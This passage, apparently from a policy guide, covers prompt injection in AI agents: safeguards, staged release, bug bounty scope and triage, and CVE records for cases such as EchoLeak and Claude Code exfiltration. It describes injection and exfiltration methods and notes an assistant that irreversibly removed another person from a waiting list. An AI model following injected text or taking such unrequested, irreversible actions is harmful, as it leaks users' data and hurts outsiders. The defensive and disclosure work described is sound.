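**Restricted modes** switch off risky features for some users or tasks. For example, a browser agent can work while logged out of every account, so a hostile page cannot make it act in the user's name. The agent can still compare public prices but cannot see the wholesaler's negotiated discounts or place an order. The agencies also recommend rules that cut an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. These rules will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and an attacker could trigger them to disrupt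 the service.

**Separating planning from reading** keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the price of a kettle on a supplier's page and add it to a spreadsheet. A planning model receives only this request and writes out the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the price. Ordinary code checks that the answer is a number and puts it in the spreadsheet. A hostile page could still supply a false price, but it could not make the agent email the spreadsheet to a stranger. David C describes a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on designing systems to withstand prompt injection.

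This design works poorly when the plan depends on what the agent reads. If a user says "do whatever my manager asks for in the email", the planner cannot write the steps without seeing the email. The agencies suggest a looser version that uses separate agents for coordinating, reading and acting, and requires several agents to approve moderately risky actions. Those approvals protect less if the approving agents run on the same model and read the same text, because one attack may work on all of them.

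Before it decides, a company can give the agent the same ordinary tasks with and without each restriction, then count how many the agent no longer finishes and how often it has to interrupt someone. The official can then compare the lost work with the reduction in possible harm.

### The case for and against a staged release

A staged release starts with few users or limited access and expands as the company learns more. Its supporters argue that tests cannot reproduce everything that happens in use. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in the real world. The agencies recommend phased deployment, with the option to roll back an agent's autonomy after failures. Anthropic released its browser agent this way, starting with 1,000 subscribers. A pilot can show which permissions people use, how often they approve requests without reading them and how much legitimate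 work the safeguards block.

A company learns much less about rare attacks from a pilot. Suppose the wholesaler's pilot covers 10,000 pages a month, a hundredth of the full amount. At the invented rate of 1 hostile page in 10,000, the agent would encounter one a month, and even the weaker model would be compromised only about once every 32 months. The company would therefore learn almost nothing about how well the agent resists injection from a quiet three-month pilot. Attackers may also ignore a product until it has enough users to be worth the effort. The company should plant harmless test injections during the pilot and not treat an absence of incidents as evidence of security.

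The main objection to a staged release is that it exposes people to a risk they did not choose. Subscribers who join a preview can at least read a warning first, but a hijacked mail agent could also leak messages from their correspondents, who have no such chance. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) describes an August 2026 case in which an AI assistant harmed an outsider, although no attacker was involved. While booking gym classes for its user, the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. That customer had never agreed to any experiment with an AI agent.

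The benefit of learning justifies some staged releases, within legal limits, but not every kind of access. A company has a good case if its users are informed volunteers, it can undo or compensate for likely harm, and outsiders have little to lose. It has a much weaker case for testing an agent on a mailbox full of other people's medical details, even with very few users. With fewer users, a failure affects fewer people, but it could harm each of them just as badly.

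### Setting an end date and reasons to stop

Under NIST's procedure, an official can authorise a system just long enough to test it in live conditions, with few users, restricted functions and extra logging. More generally, the written decision states the conditions of use, when the authorisation ends or how often the official will review it, and any events that should prompt an earlier review. The official can withdraw the authorisation if staff break the conditions. If the official refuses to authorise a system that is already running, all activity must stop.

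NIST lets an official drop the end date on an authorization if monitoring is good enough to support ongoing decisions. Few operators of AI agents should rely on that exception yet, because a successful prompt injection can leave no sign in the agent's reply and stronger attackers can appear within months. With a fixed date, someone has to look at new evidence even when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

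An empty acceptance uses the language of this procedure but constrains no one. The table compares an empty acceptance with one that the wholesaler could enforce. All entries are illustrative.

| Part of the decision | Empty acceptance | Enforceable acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | "The business" | The head of purchasing, who can switch the agent off |
| Evidence | "The vendor reports strong protection" | Browser failure rates at 1 and 15 tries for the current model and safeguards |
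| Limits | "Responsible use only" | No customer files; approved suppliers only; $2,000 of orders a day |
| End date | "Periodic review" | 90 days after approval |
| Reasons to stop | "Serious problems" | An unauthorised order, or a success rate above 1% at 15 tries in a retest |
| Reasons to review early | None | A new model, a new tool or a change to the vendor's safeguards |

An acceptance with every entry filled in can still be ineffective. The owner may lack the authority to stop a profitable product, or may renew the decision every 90 days using the same old test results. The spending limit may exist only as an instruction in the agent's prompt, where injected text could override it. The official can test the limit by asking an engineer to attempt an order above it in a test account, and should refuse to sign if the payment goes through.

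## Taking in reports of weaknesses that cannot be patched

New evidence about an accepted risk often comes from outside the company. Suppose a company sells an assistant that files incoming invoices. A researcher reports that hidden text in an invoice can make the assistant email the customer's supplier list to a stranger, and that this worked in 6 of 50 attempts. The company's engineers confirm the result but cannot guarantee that the model will never follow instructions in an invoice. They still have to decide whether the report is in scope, whether it is new, how severe it is and what to tell the researcher.

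Companies usually set out their terms for such reports in a vulnerability disclosure policy. Some also pay for valid reports through a bug bounty programme.

### What vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods examined 264 AI vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner. To find each vendor's policy on vulnerability reports, they searched bounty platforms, the vendor's website and the standard file where a site can list its security contact. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and 8% offered only a contact address.

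Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The table shows how often their policies placed each weakness in or out of scope as of 2025.

| Weakness | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failures defined by their result, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
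| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a wrong answer) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are shares of the policy mentions of each issue, so they describe few vendors. The 71% for prompt injection is 10 of 14 mentions, so at most 10 of the 264 vendors (under 4%) accepted it in writing. The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, perhaps from dividing the one inclusion by the six exclusions, but the correct share is one mention in seven, or 14%.

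Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive** (46 vendors, 17%): These vendors explain how to report AI weaknesses. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage reports. Another 29 simply add AI products or attacks to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, direct reporters to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent** (115 vendors, 44%): These vendors accept vulnerability reports, but their policies do not mention AI.
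- **Restrictive** (103 vendors, 39%): Nearly all of these are the 96 vendors with no reporting channel. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports.

A vendor whose policy does not mention AI vulnerabilities may still act on a report of one. The policy for Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention them, but the company had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection.

How a researcher describes an attack may affect whether a vendor accepts the report. The invoice attack can be described as prompt injection, which is its method, or as unauthorised data access, which is its result. Four policies excluded prompt injection, but none excluded unauthorised data access. The researcher should therefore begin the report with the stolen supplier list and then explain the injection.

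### Reasons for refusing a valid report

Eight vendors excluded AI weaknesses for lack of demonstrated impact, and seven excluded them because they considered the behaviour expected. Five said such problems could not be reproduced consistently, and four considered the risk low. Only two, including OpenAI, cited the lack of a direct fix.

The paper takes its title from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which distinguish a security hole that needs a fix from an abuse risk that is often inherent to a product feature. For example, a mail service that lets people send messages also lets them send spam, which its owner can limit without removing the ability to send. Google used this distinction to invite reports of abuse risks, and called for protections against large-scale exploitation. Vendors can also use it to turn reports away, but Google's use is better because an inherent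 weakness still needs safeguards and limits on the damage.

OpenAI has since become more open to these reports. In March 2026 it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that accepts cases where an attacker's text hijacks another person's agent (OpenAI, 2026). It may also pay for reports of flaws outside its listed categories if they point to a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who finds a new kind of model weakness may have no such steps to offer, so this condition could exclude some of the most informative reports.

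OpenAI and Anthropic still exclude jailbreaks from their main programmes. OpenAI runs occasional private bounties for particular harms, and Anthropic asks for jailbreak reports at a separate email address. According to Piao and colleagues, Google rejects jailbreak reports partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That justifies handling jailbreaks separately from the invoice attack, whose victim did nothing wrong, but the argument is weaker when the output could help someone harm other people.

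### When a report counts as new

Bounty programmes normally pay only for problems the company does not already know about. Google (2023) applied this rule in its first criteria for AI reports, and Microsoft has applied it to its Copilot assistant. In ordinary software, the rule prevents a company from paying repeatedly for one bug its engineers are already fixing. With prompt injection, a company could use the rule to reject every future report, since it already knows that the model can confuse instructions with data.

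Google's coding tool Antigravity shows how handling these reports can go wrong. Willison (2025) noted in November that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues, which made reports of them ineligible for rewards, and that the company was working to fix them. One reporter had heard that the behaviour was intended. Another was told that it was expected, a known issue and out of scope, and then published the details (AI Incident Database, *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs*, 2025).

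A researcher deciding when to publish needs to know whether the vendor plans a change. "Intended behaviour" suggests that Google planned none, while "known issue" suggests that one was coming. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Google began documenting these issues publicly only after researchers had started reporting them. Unless a vendor publishes its known issues before researchers report them, outsiders cannot check whether it already knew about a problem.

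An apparently unfixable report may include an ordinary bug that can be fixed. *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in "Antigravity"* describes a later case in which attackers used prompt injection to reach a file-searching tool that did not check its input properly. This let them bypass the product's restrictive security mode and run code. Google patched the flaw, although injected text could still mislead the model. If Google had closed the report as a known case of prompt injection, it would have missed a bug it could fix.

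Duplicate reports raise a similar problem. Anthropic's bounty rules of 7 May 2026 award one bounty for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and it goes to the first reproducible report. The company was working on a broader fix for ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. It still welcomed reports of such bypasses, but warned that it would probably close as duplicates any that the fix would cover.

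It is reasonable to close reports that a planned fix should cover, to avoid paying for dozens of ways around one faulty check. But Anthropic's engineers cannot be sure the fix will stop every reported attack, so they should keep each report as a test case and reopen it if the attack still works after the fix.

A prompt injection report is better treated as new if it would change what the vendor knows about its exposure. Underlying cause is too broad a test because nearly every prompt injection has the same one. The invoice attack would be new if the company had seen injections only in web pages, or had never seen one send data out. A reworded version of a recorded attack would be a duplicate if it reached the same tool with the same success rate.

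### Rating an attack that works only sometimes

OpenAI's bounty requires a hijacking to be reproducible at least 50% of the time, so the invoice attack, which works 12% of the time, would not qualify. Microsoft's severity table starts from the harm. It rates a prompt injection that steals another user's data as Critical if the victim does not have to do anything, and as Important if the victim has to click at least once. The assistant files invoices automatically, so the attack would start as Critical, although Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to exploit.

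Requiring a minimum success rate keeps engineers from spending days on a fluke and encourages researchers to make their attacks reliable before reporting them. But an attack that works 12% of the time is still dangerous if repeating it takes almost no effort. An attacker who sent the invoice to 1,000 customers would expect to hijack about 120 assistants. If attempts were independent, sending six invoices to a single customer would give the attacker a better than even chance of hijacking that customer's assistant.

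A 50% threshold is also hard to apply without a stated number of runs, which OpenAI's announcement does not give. In a ten-run test, chance would decide many borderline cases. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 30% would succeed at least five times in about 15% of them.

The threshold is defensible as a condition for payment, but failing to meet it is a poor reason to discard a report. A vendor should record the severity of the harm and the success rate separately, so that the rate can affect which reports engineers handle first without making a serious theft look minor.

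### Sending one report to several developers

The same invoice may also work on assistants from other companies. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations to find out why such reports often reach only one company. Three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations, but AI developers rarely seemed to share reports with competitors.

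The forms ranged from 7 fields in one of OpenAI's to 53 in that of MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. A long form can discourage people from reporting, but a short one may omit facts that engineers need. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model's version and how the person reporting the flaw accessed it, for example through the developer's own website or another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left such details to an open text box. Only two systems, Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's, included a question about whether the flaw was already public, which affects how urgently a vendor should respond.

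Longpre and colleagues designed their own form, FLARE-AI, with eight steps. It works roughly as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
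2. The reporter identifies the affected systems. Contact details are optional.
3. The form asks about the impact, the evidence and how to reproduce the flaw, and shows only the questions relevant to that type of report. Six fields are required, and the full version has up to 30.
4. The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the systems the reporter named, and the reporter chooses who receives the file.

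If the researcher named two assistants, the form could suggest both developers and CERT as recipients and send the report to all of them in one submission. The researcher could also download the file and send it privately, since FLARE-AI does not store reports by default.

The form addresses a real problem, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Security researchers tested prototypes with flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage, the sorting of reports by validity and urgency. Making reports easier to distribute could also worsen the overload on the people who receive them. Some researchers warned that reports of slightly different versions of one attack could flood the system, and suggested comparing reports by meaning instead of exact wording. The risk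 has grown with the use of AI to find bugs. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared reward programme, had paused new submissions because of an influx of AI-assisted research.

Piao and colleagues recommend that a company that builds its assistant on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or disclose which AI services it uses, so that researchers know whom else to tell.

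### Legal protection for researchers

Testing an agent can look like an attack on it, so researchers need to know whether the company might sue them. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows stated conditions. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities and in 18% of those that did not.

HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes, offers its customers two standard promises not to sue researchers. The older one covers conventional security research and is on by default for new programmes. The newer one, which HackerOne (2026) announced in January, is opt-in and covers research into how AI models behave, including ways around their safety measures. Adopting it does not change which reports a programme accepts, so a company could promise not to sue a researcher over a jailbreak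 and still refuse to pay for the report.

Policies differ on who decides whether research was done in good faith. HackerOne advises that the company should neither decide alone nor withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's programme runs on HackerOne's platform, but its rules leave the decision to Anthropic's "sole determination". This lets Anthropic act against extortion, but it also makes honest researchers depend on the judgement of the company whose product they criticised.

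A promise not to sue still leaves researchers with other risks. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers' accounts. A vendor's policy should therefore cover account bans as well as lawsuits. One company also cannot give permission on behalf of another. OpenAI requires researchers who test connections between its agents and outside tools to follow those third parties' terms. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would no longer seek charges under the main federal computer crime law over good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported. HackerOne intends its AI statement to build on that policy.

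### Paying for variants or for harm

Some programmes pay according to the type of weakness. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI systems, has offered $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's safety guardrails and $100 for extracting its hidden instructions. Researchers do not need to find a victim or show financial loss, so they can report a weakness before it becomes dangerous. Developers can also use new attacks from these reports for training and testing.

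Researchers can submit many versions of one idea, such as the 63 near-identical attacks in the 2026 competition's largest group. At 0DIN's lowest price for a guardrail bypass, a programme that paid for all 63 would spend $31,500. It would also reward researchers for producing small variations instead of looking for new methods.

Google's AI programme pays mainly for reports of attacks that harm customers. In October 2025 SecurityWeek reported rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's flagship products, and up to $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data. heise's *Google* adds that making Gemini hallucinate or look foolish is not enough, but that a prompt injection can qualify if the victim cannot see it and it changes their account.

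A researcher may find a serious weakness in an agent that cannot yet access anything valuable. If the company pays only for demonstrated harm, the researcher has a reason to delay the report until the agent can read email or make payments. The rule may also tempt people to take an attack further than necessary. A programme can avoid these problems by providing test accounts and accepting a simulated loss as proof.

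Another approach is to pay for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. In 2025 Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for verified ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. These rewards favour general methods over minor variations, although paying only the first finder gives others little reason to submit a different method later.

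Payment for prompt injection reports is best based on both harm and new information. A vendor can reserve its largest rewards for serious harm and pay less for a new method, a new attack surface or a much higher success rate. It can also reward reports that only lead to a clearer warning. Anthropic's rules allow $100 for a report that leads the company to document a security risk, which is a small reward for a finding that could change how customers use a product. The company paid the same amount for a report of prompt injection in one of its coding tools, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

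### A triage rule for a valid report with no complete fix

A vendor should keep a valid report open until it has reduced the risk as far as it reasonably can and a named person has accepted what remains. The invoice report could go through these steps:

1. **Acknowledge and reproduce it.** Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, which is a reasonable target. Engineers then run the attack 50 times on the current version. If an attack works 5% of the time, 50 independent runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. If none succeeds, they ask for the reporter's settings and logs before rejecting the report.
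2. **Repair the ordinary software faults.** The model's tendency to obey the invoice may have no complete fix, but the company can stop the assistant from emailing unknown addresses. That change gets its own owner and deadline.
3. **Set the severity by the worst realistic result.** Automatic theft of a supplier list is serious even at a 12% success rate. If engineers cannot limit the harm quickly, the company switches off outgoing email while they work on it.
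4. **Compare it with earlier reports.** A new surface, method or harmful action earns a separate record and possibly a reward. A duplicate is linked to the existing record, and its text joins the test set if it differs from those already there.
5. **Decide what to do about the remaining risk.** The manager responsible for the product either accepts it in writing, with limits and an end date, or keeps the feature off. The report's status becomes "valid, partly mitigated", because "intended behaviour" would be misleading.
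6. **Give the researcher a full answer.** Within 30 days, the company explains what it reproduced, what it changed, what remains possible and when it will test again. It also states whether it will seek a public identifier and which other vendors it has told.
7. **Agree on a publication date.** Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. Since no patch will prompt that confirmation, the company should set a date in its first full answer.

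## Giving the vulnerability a public record

The company behind the invoice assistant has confirmed the report and limited the damage, but the model can still follow instructions hidden in an invoice. The researcher, the customers and the makers of similar assistants need a shared way to refer to that weakness. For ordinary software they would use a CVE record, an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. A CVE record can describe an unfixed vulnerability, but many tools that rely on the list compare version numbers, and no version of a language model is free of prompt injection.

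### How a CVE record is made

The US agency CISA sponsors the CVE Program, and the non-profit MITRE runs it. Several hundred organisations, called numbering authorities, may issue CVE records. They include software vendors, open-source projects, bug bounty companies and research groups, and each covers a defined range of products. *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that the CSAI Foundation became the first authority specifically for AI infrastructure in April 2026. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became an authority on 28 July.

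The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the first chance to assign a number to the authority with the best-fitting scope, often the vendor. If the vulnerability is already public and that authority refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, has another authority assign the number. A vendor therefore cannot keep a public vulnerability off the list by ignoring the request.

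The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type of vulnerability, describe it in English and link to a public page about it. Naming the fixed version is recommended but not required. Authorities should assign numbers "whether or not a Fix is available".

Scanners compare the software on a company's computers with the affected versions in the list. Security teams use the numbers to match alerts from different suppliers, and they decide what to work on first partly by CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. CVSS rates an attack's complexity only as low or high and has no field for how often the attack works, so an attack that hijacks 12% of assistants could get the same score as one that hijacks 95%.

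### One vulnerability and a class of weakness

A separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), names types of mistake. SQL injection in general is CWE-89, while a SQL injection hole in a particular shop program would get its own CVE number. Prompt injection is CWE-1427. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes this entry as covering products that build prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's directives.

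The entry's guidance warns that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may belong in other categories, for example when the core mistake was to trust a third party's text. Because indirect injection is the main danger for agents, this makes the category a poor basis for counting. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 records under CWE-1427 in mid-November 2026, but none of the three best-known cases discussed below is among them. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) instead used AI agents to classify the records themselves as unrelated to AI, related to the AI supply chain or adversarial.

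A month earlier, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* had listed 19 records in the same category. GitLab and Amazon named fixed versions in their records. The records for MoviePilot, a media program, and Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents, list affected versions but no fixed one. So the CVE list can already show a product as affected without a known fix. A missing fixed version does not prove that no fix exists, since the authority may not have updated the record.

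### What the CVE Program has settled about AI

The CVE Program has had an AI working group since August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, to clarify when a vulnerability should get a CVE number. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models. Board members discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

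The minutes of that meeting do not give the draft's tests for assignment, but the Program's general rules apply to AI products and supply several:

- **Technology:** An authority may not refuse a number solely because the product uses AI.
- **Security effect:** The behaviour must have one, such as giving an attacker more access. Stealing a supplier list qualifies. Praising a book club member's lemon cake probably does not.
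- **Filters:** Getting past a detector is not normally a vulnerability in itself, unless the vendor claimed, for example, that the product detects that specific pattern.
- **Separate fixes:** Faults that engineers can fix independently should get separate numbers. If the authority cannot tell, it should use one.
- **Doubt:** An authority that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number.

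Another rule helps determine whether the number belongs to the application or the model. When several products are vulnerable because they rely on the same component, they share one number unless there is a secure way to use the component, in which case each product that uses it insecurely gets its own. A company can use a language model fairly safely to summarise invoices if the model has no tools, so an assistant that can email anyone looks like an insecure use. But there is no fully secure way to use any current model in an agent that must read strangers' messages and act on them. If the rule were applied strictly, such agents would share a single number, which would tell customers little about which product to choose or what to change.

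NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to models in nearly all cases. It proposes testing whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the issue is specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users identify and remedy it. In NVIDIA's view, a model that obeys a hostile prompt is working as designed, much as a database does during SQL injection, and the application is at fault for exposing the model. The company makes one narrow exception for models deliberately poisoned in training, because the altered model is a distinct file that customers can identify and stop using.

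The first test is based on a narrow reading of the CVE definition. NVIDIA mentions only confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the definition also covers behaviour that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's invoice fits that description well.

The second test is more persuasive for a weakness that all models share. Models still differ widely in how often they fail, and a customer can choose one that fails less often. But the useful information is the measured failure rate, which a CVE number for each model would not convey.

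The CVE Program's forum on 30 July 2026 dealt mainly with AI as a tool for finding vulnerabilities. Some participants had seen the number of reports rise tenfold or more, according to the meeting notes (CVE Program, 2026). Speakers stressed that CVE is a naming system and that a record does not show which problem an organisation should fix first. A few comments listed prompt attacks among the new risks, and others mentioned gaps in standards and categories. Participants reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the Program.

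*Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the CVE Program's design for a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities they find in other suppliers' products. The trial would produce more records but would not settle how to record weaknesses in the companies' own models.

The number of records is already growing quickly. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast 70,135 records for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Adding a record for every model and every measured weakness would lengthen a list that users already struggle to process.

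### Four cases

| Case | Affected versions | Fixed version | Weakness category | Score in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) | None given | None given, though Microsoft repaired the service | CWE-74, injection | 9.3 |
| Claude Code (CVE-2026-54316) | 0.2.54 up to 2.1.162 | 2.1.163 | CWE-183, CWE-200 and CWE-515 | 6.0 |
| Gemini CLI (CVE-2026-12537) | All before 0.39.1 | 0.39.1 | CWE-20, improper input validation | 10 |
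| A model's general susceptibility | Every version, to varying degrees | None | CWE-1427 at best | No record |

EchoLeak was a prompt injection attack on Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. The attacker's text made Copilot retrieve private data and place it in a web address, which carried it to the attacker's server. The security company Aim Labs reported the attack in January 2025. After Microsoft rolled out its fix, Willison (2025) noted in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that attacks of this kind had already appeared in a dozen products.

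Microsoft's record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, has a one-sentence description and a dash in place of a version number. A tag marks Copilot as a hosted-only service, so customers have nothing to install. The record does not date the repair, but Promptfoo's *EchoLeak Zero-Click Data Exfiltration*, an entry in a separate catalogue of AI attacks, dates it to May 2025, before Microsoft published the CVE record on 11 June. The record therefore documents one route that Microsoft had already closed and does not cover Copilot's remaining susceptibility to injected text.

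**The Claude Code record** concerns a route by which stolen data could leave Anthropic's coding agent. The agent had a list of websites it could open without asking the user. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), the list included all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish files. An attacker who had already injected text could make the agent request particular files from the attacker's own pages, and the site's download counts would then reveal the data. Version 2.1.163 fixed this vulnerability. The model may still obey injected text, but it can no longer send data out by that unguarded route.

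The official score for the Claude Code vulnerability is 6.0, or medium, on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* gives it a score of 9.1, or critical, on version 3.1. A company that handles critical vulnerabilities first could treat it very differently depending on which page it read.

*Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (CVE Program, 2026) describes an ordinary software bug in Google's coding agent. The agent runs inside a container meant to isolate it from the rest of the computer. The program that starts the container did not handle its input safely, so on automated build systems a malicious settings file could run commands before the isolation took effect. The attacker did not have to fool a language model. The vulnerability received the maximum severity score, but correcting the program removed it, which made it much easier to resolve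 than prompt injection.

Even this bug went without a CVE record for two months after its finders disclosed it on 24 April 2026, until Google published one. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2026) listed it under Snyk's own identifier because no CVE number was available. During those two months, a scanner that relied only on CVE numbers could not have found it.

Repairs like these leave the model's general susceptibility to prompt injection in place. The records for Copilot and Claude Code show that prompt injection can receive a CVE number when it involves a specific fault in a specific product. Someone who counts only CVE records would see a series of solved problems and miss the weakness they share.

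### Gaps in the surrounding tools

Customers may not learn of a vulnerability even after its CVE record is published. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* counts 50 CVE numbers associated with Claude, and the scanning technology covers only 44% of them. Scanners are even less able to find vulnerabilities in a hosted service like Copilot, because the customer's computers hold no copy to inspect.

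CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers are using. Federal agencies must act on it, and many companies follow it voluntarily. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A model's general susceptibility to attack does not meet the first condition, and prompt injection fits the other two poorly.

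CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code without the system owner's permission. But in a prompt injection, the attacker may supply only a sentence, and the agent then uses tools that its owner allowed it to use. The remedy is normally an update, but CISA also accepts removing a product that nobody can update, so it could list an agent with an unfixed weakness and tell agencies to remove it. That advice would be clear but drastic for a weakness that competing products share.

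Conventional vulnerabilities in AI software do enter the catalogue. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that one of September's additions was in LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models. Such entries have become more urgent since June, when CISA (2026) issued a new patching directive. It gives federal agencies as little as three days to patch the most dangerous vulnerabilities, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Agencies have to weigh any weakness that is absent from the catalogue against problems that carry a deadline.

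VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a format in which suppliers state whether a vulnerability affects their product. The four basic statuses are "not affected", "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". Red Hat's notice on EchoLeak, for example, gives the status "known not affected".

A supplier with an unfixed weakness should choose "affected" and say what the customer can do. In CSAF, the file format used for Red Hat's notice, the supplier can record that no fix is available or planned, or describe a mitigation. The invoice company would choose "affected" and list its restriction on outgoing email as a mitigation. VEX works well for recording that a product is affected and has no fix, but the supplier would have to put the attack success rate in a free-text note, which automated tools would probably ignore.

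The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST maintains, adds severity scores, weakness categories and standardised product names to CVE records. On 15 April 2026 NIST announced that it would do this only for vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, in software the federal government uses, or in software a presidential order defines as critical. All other vulnerabilities have the lowest priority and no scheduled date, as flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* recounts.

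Microsoft rated the EchoLeak attack 9.3, partly because it judged that the effects could spread beyond Copilot. The database's analysts judged that they could not and gave it 7.5, so customers could compare the two opinions. For a vulnerability in a small open-source agent outside NIST's three groups, customers may now have only the numbering authority's score, or none. Vendors that number their own vulnerabilities therefore need to fill in the product names, categories and scores carefully, because there may be nobody else to do it later.

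### Records designed for AI systems

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) can record a measured weakness without treating it as a fault that someone will patch. Its report on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gives the result of a test with Garak, a program that sends models a set of known attacks (AVID, 2026). The report lists the model, its developer, the company that hosted it, the name of the test and the date, 10 March 2026. The model resisted 253 of 256 prompt injection attempts, a score of 98.8%, so the attack success rate was about 1.2%.

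The counts are more informative than the percentage because they let a reader judge the uncertainty. If the attempts were independent, three failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.4%. The entry also makes clear that it is a measurement and names the exact test, so someone else can repeat it. Since gpt-oss-20b is open-weight, its developer cannot change a copy that a customer has downloaded. A hosted model may change under the same name, so an old measurement may no longer apply.

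AVID marks the score with a green dot, which could falsely reassure readers because Garak's attacks come from a fixed list and do not adapt to the model. The report also describes a model without a mailbox, payment system or other tools, so customers cannot learn from it how much damage a successful attack would do.

Promptfoo's catalogue covers some of what a CVE record leaves out. Its EchoLeak entry states what access the attacker needs and notes that the attack has no documented independent reproduction. However, it gives no severity rating.

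GCVE, a decentralised system of vulnerability identifiers, is drafting a way for outsiders to propose corrections and additions to existing CVE records. The draft would keep these proposals under separate identifiers so readers could distinguish them from the original authority's information (GCVE, 2026). A researcher might use such a system to attach a new failure rate to a vendor's record without the vendor's cooperation.

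### A model entry

The entry below shows how the invoice company could record its unfixed weakness. The company, numbers and dates are invented. The CVE Program sets aside numbers beginning with CVE-1900 for examples.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
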